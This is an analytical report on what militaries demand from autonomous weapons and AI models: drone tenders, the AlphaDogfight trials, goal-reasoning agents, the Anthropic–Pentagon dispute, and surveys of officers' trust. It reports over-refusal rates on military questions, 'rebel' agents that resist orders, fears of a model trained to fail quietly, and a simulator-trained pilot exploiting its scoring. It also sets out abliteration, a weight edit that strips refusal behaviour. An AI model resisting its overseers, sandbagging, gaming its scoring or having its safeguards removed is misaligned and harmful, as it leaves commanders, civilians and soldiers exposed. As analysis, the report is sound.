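Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that programme officials said they deliberately avoided detailed specifications to leave room for new ideas. Leaving them out also made sense for the simplest drones, because a soldier who steers a drone through its camera can abort by turning away, and Directive 3000.09 applies to a weapon whether or not a tender cites it. The tender for the third round, which NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* dates to September 28, 2026, comes with a "Weaponized UAS Software Safety Program" and a guide to the safety data that companies must supply. This suggests officials saw a need for more explicit rules as the drones became more capable.

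The supply-chain rules count against this charitable reading. Federal law already restricts parts from China and some other countries, yet the buyers wrote stricter limits into a gate, extended them to batteries and motors, and send inspectors to check. Evidently, they don't leave a matter to other rules when they care enough about it. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* is also optional and only "encourages" programme managers to apply its safety principles. In the department's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), Hegseth exempted small drones from most airworthiness checks and from materiel release, the process by which an army confirms that equipment is safe to issue.

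Buyers write human control into some tenders. In a call for rifles and guns that can shoot down drones, DIU wants self-aiming rounds for "manually selected" targets, so a soldier chooses the target and the machine improves the shot. By contrast, DIU wants "autonomous mission execution" in a ship-launched drone that can deliver 1,000-pound bombs, according to MeriTalk. Buyers seem to ask for as much human control as they expect to be practical, since a rifle is always in a soldier's hands, while a drone far out at sea may lose its link.

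The buyers seem to rely on other rules to keep a warhead from exploding too early or in the wrong hands. It is much harder to identify the rule they rely on for a drone that has lost contact and is still looking for a target. The directive's general limits and senior review would apply if the drone chose its own targets, but the tender rewards persistence after contact is lost and sets no matching test of restraint. The new safety documents may close that gap. One practical sign that they had would be a trial in which officials cut the link, move the target away, drive a civilian vehicle into its place, and fail any drone that attacks.

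### From simulated dogfights to real ones

Air-combat trials show how strongly scoring can shape a machine's behaviour. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' AI pilots flew simulated F-16s against each other using only guns. Heron Systems, a small company, won the tournament, and its AI then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds.

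Pope and colleagues, whose Lockheed Martin entry came second, set out the scoring rule in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (2021). A fighter did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the line of its nose. If r is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − r) / 2500

The damage rate is zero at 3,000 feet and rises to its maximum of 1 at 500 feet. If two jets fly straight at each other and close at 1,500 feet per second, they spend about 1.7 seconds in the scoring zone. An AI that aims perfectly throughout does as much damage as it would in 0.8 seconds at 500 feet. A human pilot can hardly hold that aim for so long while also avoiding a collision.

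Heron's AI won largely with these head-on shots. Air Force training rules discourage them because jets closing at that speed can easily collide and kill both pilots, a danger that didn't exist in the simulator. The AI also knew its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor provides. It was aggressive in the sense that it accepted great risk to its own aircraft, and it learned to do this because the scoring rewarded damage and barely penalized the risk.

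The Lockheed team made aggressiveness an explicit design choice. It trained one shooting program to take aggressive shots, including head-on ones, and another to keep a safer position for longer. A higher-level program chose between them from moment to moment. Engineers can therefore adjust this form of aggressiveness quite precisely, although the higher-level program's choices may be hard to predict.

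DARPA and the Air Force next put AI pilots into the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Human pilots on board could switch off the AI. The X-62A practised defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally flew nose-to-nose against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it.

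These AI pilots had to follow the Air Force's safety rules for training. Their opponent was a person in a real aircraft, so everyone involved took the danger of breaking those rules seriously. DARPA had publicised a 5–0 score in 2020, but this time it declined to say which side won and instead publicised safe conduct, saying that the human pilots on board never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

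The two trials suggest that an aggressive style comes from the scoring rather than the technology, and that developers can teach a learning system to respect limits. They don't show that such a system would respect limits in battle, because the X-62A's pilots, the planned exercise and the training range all reduced the chance of surprise. Collaborative Combat Aircraft will have nobody on board and should cost much less than a crewed fighter, so the Air Force may want them to take risks it wouldn't accept with the X-62A. Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, now supplies mission software for one of the prototypes.

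### Agents that choose their own goals

American defence researchers have also worked on machines with initiative in the full sense. The Naval Research Laboratory has studied "goal reasoning" since about 2010, when Molineaux, Klenk and Aha described an early system in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. An ordinary planning program looks for a way to reach the goal that people gave it. Theirs can change the goal, in four steps, which are easy to follow with the drone swarm that arrives to find the enemy's tanks gone:

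1. It compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect, and notices that the tanks are missing.
2. It looks for an explanation, such as that the tanks have scattered to hide.
3. It forms a new goal that fits the explanation, such as watching the bridge they were heading for.
4. It decides whether the new goal should replace the old one, wait, or run alongside it.

Predictability depends mostly on the third and fourth steps. If engineers write a short list of permitted goals, a commander can read it and foresee the range of outcomes, but no such list exists if the machine can invent goals or learn them from experience. Later work at the laboratory applied goal reasoning to uncrewed wingmen in simulated long-range air combat. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) went further by considering agents that can refuse or resist an order, for instance because they have information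 that the person giving it lacks. Such an agent could save lives if someone ordered a strike on a building without knowing that children were inside, but commanders would still have to trust its reasons for refusing.

There seems to be no public case of a weapon in service that sets its own goals in this way. The Air Force's Golden Horde project came closer to a working weapon with a more cautious design. It linked small bombs by radio so they could share what they detected and switch targets after release. The bombs could choose only from a "playbook" that people had written, and the Air Force stressed that they could not break their rules of engagement. In the first test, in December 2020, two bombs found the jammer they were looking for, but a software loading error prevented them from redirecting to it, so they flew to a fail-safe location instead. Later tests went better, but the Air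 Force chose not to put the bombs into service and moved the research into a simulated environment.

This is weak evidence about demand, since most military research never reaches the field and the Air Force may have stopped for ordinary budget reasons. Still, when it did build bombs that could make some choices, it limited them to options it had approved beforehand.

### What Chinese tenders ask for

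In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used Chinese procurement records to study what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys. They searched more than 66,000 records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. The largest group was for autonomous vehicles. The PLA was also buying AI to analyse intelligence, predict when equipment would need maintenance, wage electronic warfare and recognise targets.

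CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on a much larger sample, more than 9,000 requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. It found demand for software that helps commanders decide faster, combines data from many sensors, tracks ships and satellites, and coordinates drones. This demand fits the emphasis on tempo in Chinese military writing. But faster decisions don't have to mean a lower engagement threshold, because an officer with better information could also use the time saved to check a target.

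Both studies sort the tenders by what the AI should do, so they provide little evidence of how often the PLA asks for an off switch or limits on where a system can operate. They also cover only public documents, which probably exclude the PLA's most sensitive weapons. Nor does a tender show that the PLA received what it requested. In October 2025, Reuters reported on a PLA tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but it could not establish whether anyone had delivered them. The Chinese journal articles that Bresnick reviewed are better evidence of an interest in predictability.

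### Fewer independent testers

A requirement matters only if someone can check whether the machine meets it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In December 2024 the Pentagon published a manual on how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems in such trials. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using contractors, which was expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon later asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

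Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work the armed services already did. The argument has some merit, since the services have their own test agencies. The Gauntlets also put drones in front of soldiers much sooner than a traditional programme would, but they are meant to pick winners quickly. An independent tester can spend months on rare failures, which matter most for a weapon that must almost never attack the wrong vehicle. Showing that a recogniser makes no more than one mistake in 5,000 takes about 15,000 error-free trials, more than eight times the number of sorties in the second Gauntlet.

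The Pentagon has also been speeding up the safety reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that reviewers must now treat a delay in handling a request as an operational risk. A central task force will keep shared technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for them to use. Sharing that evidence could save time without weakening a review, because a second base wouldn't need to repeat the first one's work. Counting delay as a risk, however, puts pressure on reviewers who would like more evidence. Hegseth also wants to cut software approvals from months to days or weeks, but only for "tested, validated systems", so faster approval still depends on having enough testers.

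### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the Pentagon's scattered drone efforts together. He had already put most of them under a single manager in June, including ground vehicles, nearly all drone boats, and software for autonomy and swarming (Breaking Defense, 2026). The new command would go further by both buying autonomous systems and using them in combat. It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning it could do some of what the Army or Navy does (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt has until October 1, 2027 to make the command ready for its first operations.

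Under the approved mission statement, which Vincent quotes from a November 30 memo, the command is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It should also "operationalize adaptation", deliver lasting combat power and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The statement doesn't mention control or predictability, or call for machines with initiative. The adaptation that Hegseth described in September is something people do, with soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs improving the equipment together.

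A mission statement is short and therefore weak evidence, and the commands that run bombers and submarines don't need to mention safe handling in theirs. The team's leaders also wrote in October that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). But they want to measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a solution that the forces can field and scale up. The Army's new autonomy command has a blunter aim. *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) quotes it as readiness "to destroy the enemy and ensure our Army never enters a fair fight".

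Putting buyers and users in one command could make drones more predictable. Troops who work beside a drone have good reason to reject one that turns on them or blocks their radios, and a company can fix a fault sooner if troops report it directly. Civilians near the target have no similar say. The command would also decide what to buy, judge whether it works and answer for the results, so it would have less reason to look for failures that its own troops don't notice.

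Systems that are constantly adapted must also be retested constantly under the directive. Automated tests could do much of that work, but the command would have to pay for them and accept a delay whenever a new version failed. Project Agincourt plans to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. The project's leaders say the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws.

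## What governments demand from suppliers of general-purpose models

The US Department of War can set the requirements for a drone before anyone builds it. It has less say over general-purpose models, because companies train them mainly for civilian customers and attach rules about their use. In 2026, Anthropic's rules for its Claude models led to a public dispute with the department. Court papers from the dispute quote private emails and internal memos, so they are unusually good evidence of what the department wants from a supplier.

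### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own models, called Claude Gov, and looser usage rules than commercial customers did. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

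In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

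Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but considers today's models "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He objects to mass surveillance mostly on grounds of values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argues that the law has not caught up with how AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

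Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other implied it was essential. He refused on February 26 and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

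### The designation and the lawsuits

On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others that relied on it. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

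Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had written the four-page memo that justified the label. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and he complained about the company's hostility in the press. Yet on the day the letter arrived, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

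Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

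The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute, a 2018 procurement law. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 that the department could exclude Claude. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

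*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) reports that the petition was still pending on November 20 and predicts that the court will grant it. Unless the full court intervenes, the department can keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### Usage policy, refusals and the off switch

Officials often treated Anthropic's rules as if they gave the company control over Claude in the field. A military buyer can object to three separate things, each with its own remedy.

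| | What it is | Its place in the dispute | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | contract terms on permitted uses | the two forbidden uses | renegotiate or change supplier |
| Trained refusals | the model declines certain requests | a health agency's trouble with commercial Claude in 2025 | test the model; order a version with fewer refusals |
| Off switch | the supplier can disable or alter a model in service | Michael's main fear | run the model where the supplier cannot reach it |

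Only the contract barred the two forbidden uses. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the ban and could not see the department's prompts. Refusals had caused trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude declined some requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Anthropic also gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the department or a contractor has installed it. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

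The department's remaining fear was that Anthropic might train a future model to fail quietly at tasks the company disapproved of, and that tests might miss it. This is a real weakness of models that their makers cannot fully explain. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" at the oral argument in May. But every supplier's models have the same weakness, and the government could distinguish Anthropic only by pointing to a lack of trust. Lin found no evidence that the company would sabotage its product. The D.C. Circuit's majority required less proof and held that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

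Michael had a better argument about the usage policy. He told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception for a forbidden use. No commander would want to call a company during a missile attack. Lin noted, however, that nothing in the record showed Anthropic seeking any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

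### What other suppliers accepted

Less is publicly known about the terms other companies accepted. Any company that has signed a new AI contract with the department since January presumably had to accept "any lawful use". Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He was writing about a rival, so his verdict deserves some caution. If the layer can block requests, the department accepted a technical restraint from OpenAI while rejecting a contractual one from Anthropic. That would suggest it objected less to limits themselves than to a supplier's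 claim to decide what the military may do.

The government remained interested in Anthropic's models but evidently wanted them without the company's conditions. In April, officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

### The contract terms of NSPM-11

President Trump turned that preference into general policy in June. In NSPM-11, the White House tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can do any of the following to an AI system the forces depend on:

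- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval

The ban on unapproved changes makes models more predictable, because a supplier can't replace the model that officers have tested with one that behaves differently. But if the supplier discovers a dangerous fault, it must wait for approval before it can install a fix. The supplier also may not disable a system, even in an emergency, so the government has to be able to notice the danger and stop the system itself.

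It is less clear whether the policy forbids usage restrictions like Anthropic's. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use", and a contract term that a company cannot enforce technically may not count as a capability to "prevent use". But a company could also try to prevent use by suing to enforce the term. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) takes the broader reading, under which companies that want to limit the government's use of their products risk losing their contracts.

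As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company cannot avoid it by selling its model through a larger defence firm. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

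The White House defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The administration wants control of AI to stay within that chain, even when a supplier is trying to prevent an accident. These contract terms protect the commander from the company that built the software, while Directive 3000.09 mostly protects people from a weapon that acts against its commander's intent.

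### Who should decide

Elected governments have a strong claim to decide which lawful uses of force are acceptable, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's usage policy. If every supplier set its own limits, what a unit could do would depend on which model it had, and a new chief executive could change the rules. Amodei accepts much of this, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

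The weak point in the government's case is the word "lawful". The executive branch writes many of the rules that apply to its own weapons, and the department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 or waive its senior review. The department could therefore promise to use Claude only lawfully and still use it in a fully autonomous weapon approved by its own procedure. On surveillance, the White House prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful" activities, but this would not stop the legal bulk purchases of data that worry Amodei.

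Suppliers can reply that they know their models best. Anthropic trained Claude, studied its failures and concluded that the model could not reliably run an autonomous weapon. It also offered to work with the department on making models more reliable, but Amodei says the department did not accept. The other vendors' silence is weak evidence that their models were ready, since a company that wants a contract has little reason to disclose its product's faults. The case for listening to suppliers is also stronger now that the Pentagon has fewer testers of its own.

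But a supplier's greater knowledge of its model is a better reason for a duty to warn than for a veto. A department that has been warned could run its own tests and accept the risk, as it does with other equipment. The argument also covers only the weapons exception. Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow, so for the surveillance exception the company has to rely on a seller's ordinary freedom to decline a sale.

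The two claims conflict less than the dispute suggests, because the department can insist on unrestricted models and a company can refuse to supply them. Lin made a similar point at a March hearing quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, saying that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". Much of the litigation is about the punishment that followed Anthropic's refusal. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the September ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what could get them the same label. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the concern matters for safety as well as business, because a supplier that fears punishment may not disclose its doubts about a model.

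### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

Most of this argument concerned contracts, but soldiers are more likely to encounter a model that refuses to answer. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first test of how often models refuse legitimate military questions in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models.

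US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The team tested 31 public models on them. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then checked whether each flagged reply was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 percent of the questions for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 percent, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 percent and evaded another 12.8 percent. EdgeRunner's own 20B model, a military adaptation of an OpenAI model, still refused 96.7 percent, so further training on military material had barely changed its refusal rate.

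The veterans chose questions likely to provoke refusals, so these figures do not measure how often models refuse soldiers in general. If one question in 50 were of this kind, and a model refused 95 percent of those and nothing else, it would refuse about 2 percent of all questions. The team also tested public models, not government versions such as Claude Gov. The test contained no questions that a model should refuse, so a model that answered any question from anyone would get a perfect score.

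The team then tried to remove refusals from its 20B model with a technique called abliteration. Engineers record the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts, μ, and on harmless ones, ν. The difference, μ − ν, gives the direction in which the model's activity shifts when a request looks harmful. Call that direction r, scaled to length 1. They then replace each matrix W that writes to the model's running internal state with

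W′ = W − rrᵀW

For any input x, the output's component along r is now rᵀW′x = rᵀWx − (rᵀr)rᵀWx. This is zero because rᵀr = 1, so that part of the model can no longer produce the signal that leads to a refusal. The team used software that varied the edit's strength across layers and searched for good settings.

| Version of the 20B model | Veterans' questions answered | Change in military task scores | Change in general task scores |
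|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | – | – |
| Moderate edit | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Strong edit | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Strongest edit | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

A moderate edit did little harm to the model's performance, but removing nearly all refusals made it noticeably worse at its work, and editing it further made it answer fewer questions again. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that developers should build military models from scratch, without training them to refuse in ways that obstruct missions. They may be right, but they did not test this, and their employer would benefit if the military agreed.

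### Predictable, aggressive or only obedient

Refusals make a model harder to predict. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 percent of the veterans' questions with its reasoning mode off and 83 percent with it on. But on a set of 1,047 machine-written questions, it refused 84 percent with reasoning off and 75 percent with it on, so an officer could hardly guess which setting would get an answer.

However, removing refusals can introduce errors, which are a worse kind of surprise. A soldier who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a wrong answer may look just like a right one. If a model got 80 of 100 task questions right, a 14.3 percent fall would mean about 11 more mistakes. When the researchers examined cases that the original model got right and a heavily edited one got wrong, they found no major pattern, so users would have trouble learning when to distrust the edited model. A model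 that never had the refusals might avoid this problem.

There is much less reason to think that removing refusals makes a model aggressive. The refusals in this test mostly depended on the topic, such as explosives, and not on the strength of the evidence about a target. A model that declines every question about air strikes would block a strike whether the evidence about the target was strong or weak, so its refusals do not work like a high engagement threshold. They could still restrain a force by accident if the model helped to choose targets. The study did not measure whether the edited model recommended more attacks, which simulated crises test more directly.

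The clearest effect is on obedience, which raises the question of whom the model obeys. A model with no refusals obeys whoever is using it, including a soldier exceeding orders or an enemy with a captured laptop. A model that answered only to the chain of command would have to refuse both. FitzGerald and colleagues want to remove only the refusals that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission and to keep other safety behaviours, so even they want the model to refuse some instructions. Someone still has to decide which refusals to keep, and under NSPM-11 a supplier could no longer change that choice in a fielded system without the government's approval.

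## What officers and soldiers say they trust, and how they act

Directives, tenders and contracts show what institutions want from military machines. The officers and soldiers who have to use the machines may want something else, and they have some control over how the machines are used. A unit can leave a system it distrusts in its crate, or follow one it likes without checking. Researchers have mostly surveyed these people about what would earn their trust. A few have also given them a machine's advice and recorded what they did with it.

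### Senior American officers

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an experiment he ran in October 2023 on trust in AI among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military draws its generals and admirals from the officers these colleges teach. Nearly 100 officers took part, according to his article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

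He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose attributes are set at random. Because the attributes vary independently, the researcher can estimate from the average ratings how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied in platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, civilians killed, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country uses the technology.

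The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In steps on the 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| highest civilian toll instead of 0–2 deaths | −.31 | −1.2 |
| full autonomy, when used for strikes | −.12 | −0.5 |
| full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −.09 | −0.4 |
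| high instead of medium contribution to the mission | +.05 | +0.2 |
| intelligence collection instead of strikes | +.07 | +0.3 |
| international regulation instead of none | +.09 | +0.4 |
| maximum instead of moderate precision | +.11 | +0.4 |

Full autonomy reduced trust, but mean trust in fully autonomous systems was still above the midpoint at .59, or about 3.4 on the original scale. Systems that shared control with a person scored .68. The officers also gave manually operated systems lower ratings, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. If the effects are additive, maximum precision (+.11) would more than offset full autonomy (−.09). The larger drop in trust for strikes suggests that the effects are not always additive. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent from a strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

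Civilian deaths affected trust most. Mean trust fell to .47 at the highest toll, the only average below the midpoint that Lushenko discusses. More than about 20 civilian deaths reduced trust however much the system contributed to the mission. This counts against the idea that senior officers want machines that attack on weak evidence. But one officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. The size of the effect also depends on the options offered, because the casualty figures covered a huge range while the mission's success varied only from "low" to "high".

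The officers trusted regulated systems more, and about equally whether the rules were international (mean trust .67) or American (.66). They may want rules without minding where they come from, which weakens any contrast between them and the US diplomats who resisted stricter international wording in Geneva. Their trust also did not depend on whether China, Russia or an ally used the same technology.

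Lushenko's study has some ordinary weaknesses. The sample was small and not random, and some descriptions were implausible, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. He presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a technology for use in a war that had already begun. They answered fairly consistently, however, giving the same rating 87 percent of the time when he repeated a scenario.

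A more serious problem is that the descriptions included the outcome. An officer who reads that a system killed no more than two civilians has no reason to worry about what it might do. Lushenko also defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected. That makes predictability almost part of what he measures, and he could not vary it separately to see how much officers value it.

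In an earlier account of his war college research, Lushenko noted that officers could support adopting a technology they did not trust. For example, a commander might distrust an autonomous drone but still want one because the alternative is to send a soldier.

Younger people may accept more errors. In November 2023 Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. He reports in the Modern War Institute article that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. In effect, they accepted more attacks on the wrong targets in return for mission success. It is unclear whether they will become more cautious as they gain experience and rank.

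### Soldiers who would operate the weapons

For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues surveyed more than 130 soldiers lower in the hierarchy, most of them American. They ran the survey online and at field exercises between December 2023 and September 2024. The researchers work at the US Army's armaments centre in New Jersey, which develops weapons, and they wanted guidance for its engineers.

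Respondents' opinions ranged from never using a lethal autonomous weapon to letting AI identify, target and attack by itself. Most favoured developing such weapons and expected them to make units more lethal and less likely to take casualties. They were more comfortable with machines searching for and identifying targets than attacking them, and they didn't regard the machines as teammates.

The soldiers' requests resemble the controllability rules in Directive 3000.09. They wanted to control a weapon from first detection to attack, and above all to have an emergency stop that could prevent harm to civilians or friendly troops. They wanted the system to display its status, its conclusions and how it had reached them. They also asked for its past success and failure rates and the results of independent tests in harsh conditions. The Pentagon has since halved the staff of its independent testing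 office, which could have supplied some of those results.

The soldiers also complained that machines are inflexible and adapt poorly to unexpected events. They might be asking for initiative, or for something more modest, such as robustness. A soldier who has watched a robot get stuck in mud may only want it to keep doing its assigned job in more places. The same soldiers worried about batteries, weather and lost connections, and some expected they would have to stay close to the machine and watch it carefully.

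Some of the most useful figures come from small samples. Mezzacappa and colleagues asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report of a person, a robot dog or a vehicle. All of them required at least 60 percent, and the average requirement was 70 to 80 percent. In written answers to another questionnaire, soldiers asked for at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted perfect identification of civilians and friendly troops.

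Under the threshold formula, someone who attacks at 75 percent confidence treats a wrongful attack as three times as bad as a missed target, and waiting for 90 percent makes it nine times as bad. But the 22 soldiers' answers also covered earlier steps, such as deciding whether to track something, for which a lower threshold would be justified. An AI's stated confidence may also be wrong.

Ten soldiers answered a pilot questionnaire that came closer to measuring aggressiveness by comparing two standard rules for opening fire. Under "weapons tight", troops may shoot only at what they have identified as hostile, whereas under "weapons free" they may shoot at anything they have not identified as friendly. The difference between the two answers would indicate how much soldiers want a machine's threshold to change with their orders. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report separate results for the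 two rules, and ten people would be too few to settle the question.

The armaments centre also studied 114 soldiers in six events, which ranged from a tabletop war game to live firing. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers attached recorders to soldiers' uniforms and questioned the soldiers before and after they used armed drones and robot dogs. The equipment often failed. One live exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and a robot dog malfunctioned before two of its six operators could finish practising.

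The researchers also concluded that their questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. One group covered whether the machine followed the mission plan, another how dangerous it seemed, and a third how it compared with a soldier, but a fourth made little sense. The researchers had not yet published any trust results. The problems with their questionnaire are a reason for caution about simpler surveys, including Lushenko's, that rely on a single question about trust.

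Soldiers may also distrust a machine that a person controls at every moment. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed the specialists who direct air strikes for American ground troops. According to the Modern War Institute article, they preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. People flew the drones remotely, so the doubts cannot have been about software choosing targets. Drone operators disputed the findings.

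### Officers in Finland, Australia and Britain

Finnish officers seem more willing to accept uncertainty. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed 134 students on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. Most such students have served 10 to 15 years. The researchers told respondents to assume that each proposal was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two common reasons to object.

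One proposal was to limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Many officers had always considered this too strict, but the answers shifted markedly in autumn 2025, when most respondents wanted to use AI as widely as possible. They argued that limits would give the enemy the advantage. Turunen and Keinonen report no statistical test of this shift, and they compared different classes of students, so the results do not show that anyone changed their mind.

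The Finnish officers still wanted a person to supervise decisions and bear responsibility for lethal force. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous machines but not to people. Many would rely on an AI system's picture of the battlefield if the armed forces had tested it well and the officers could understand how it worked. The American soldiers asked for similar conditions, though the Finns were more eager to use AI.

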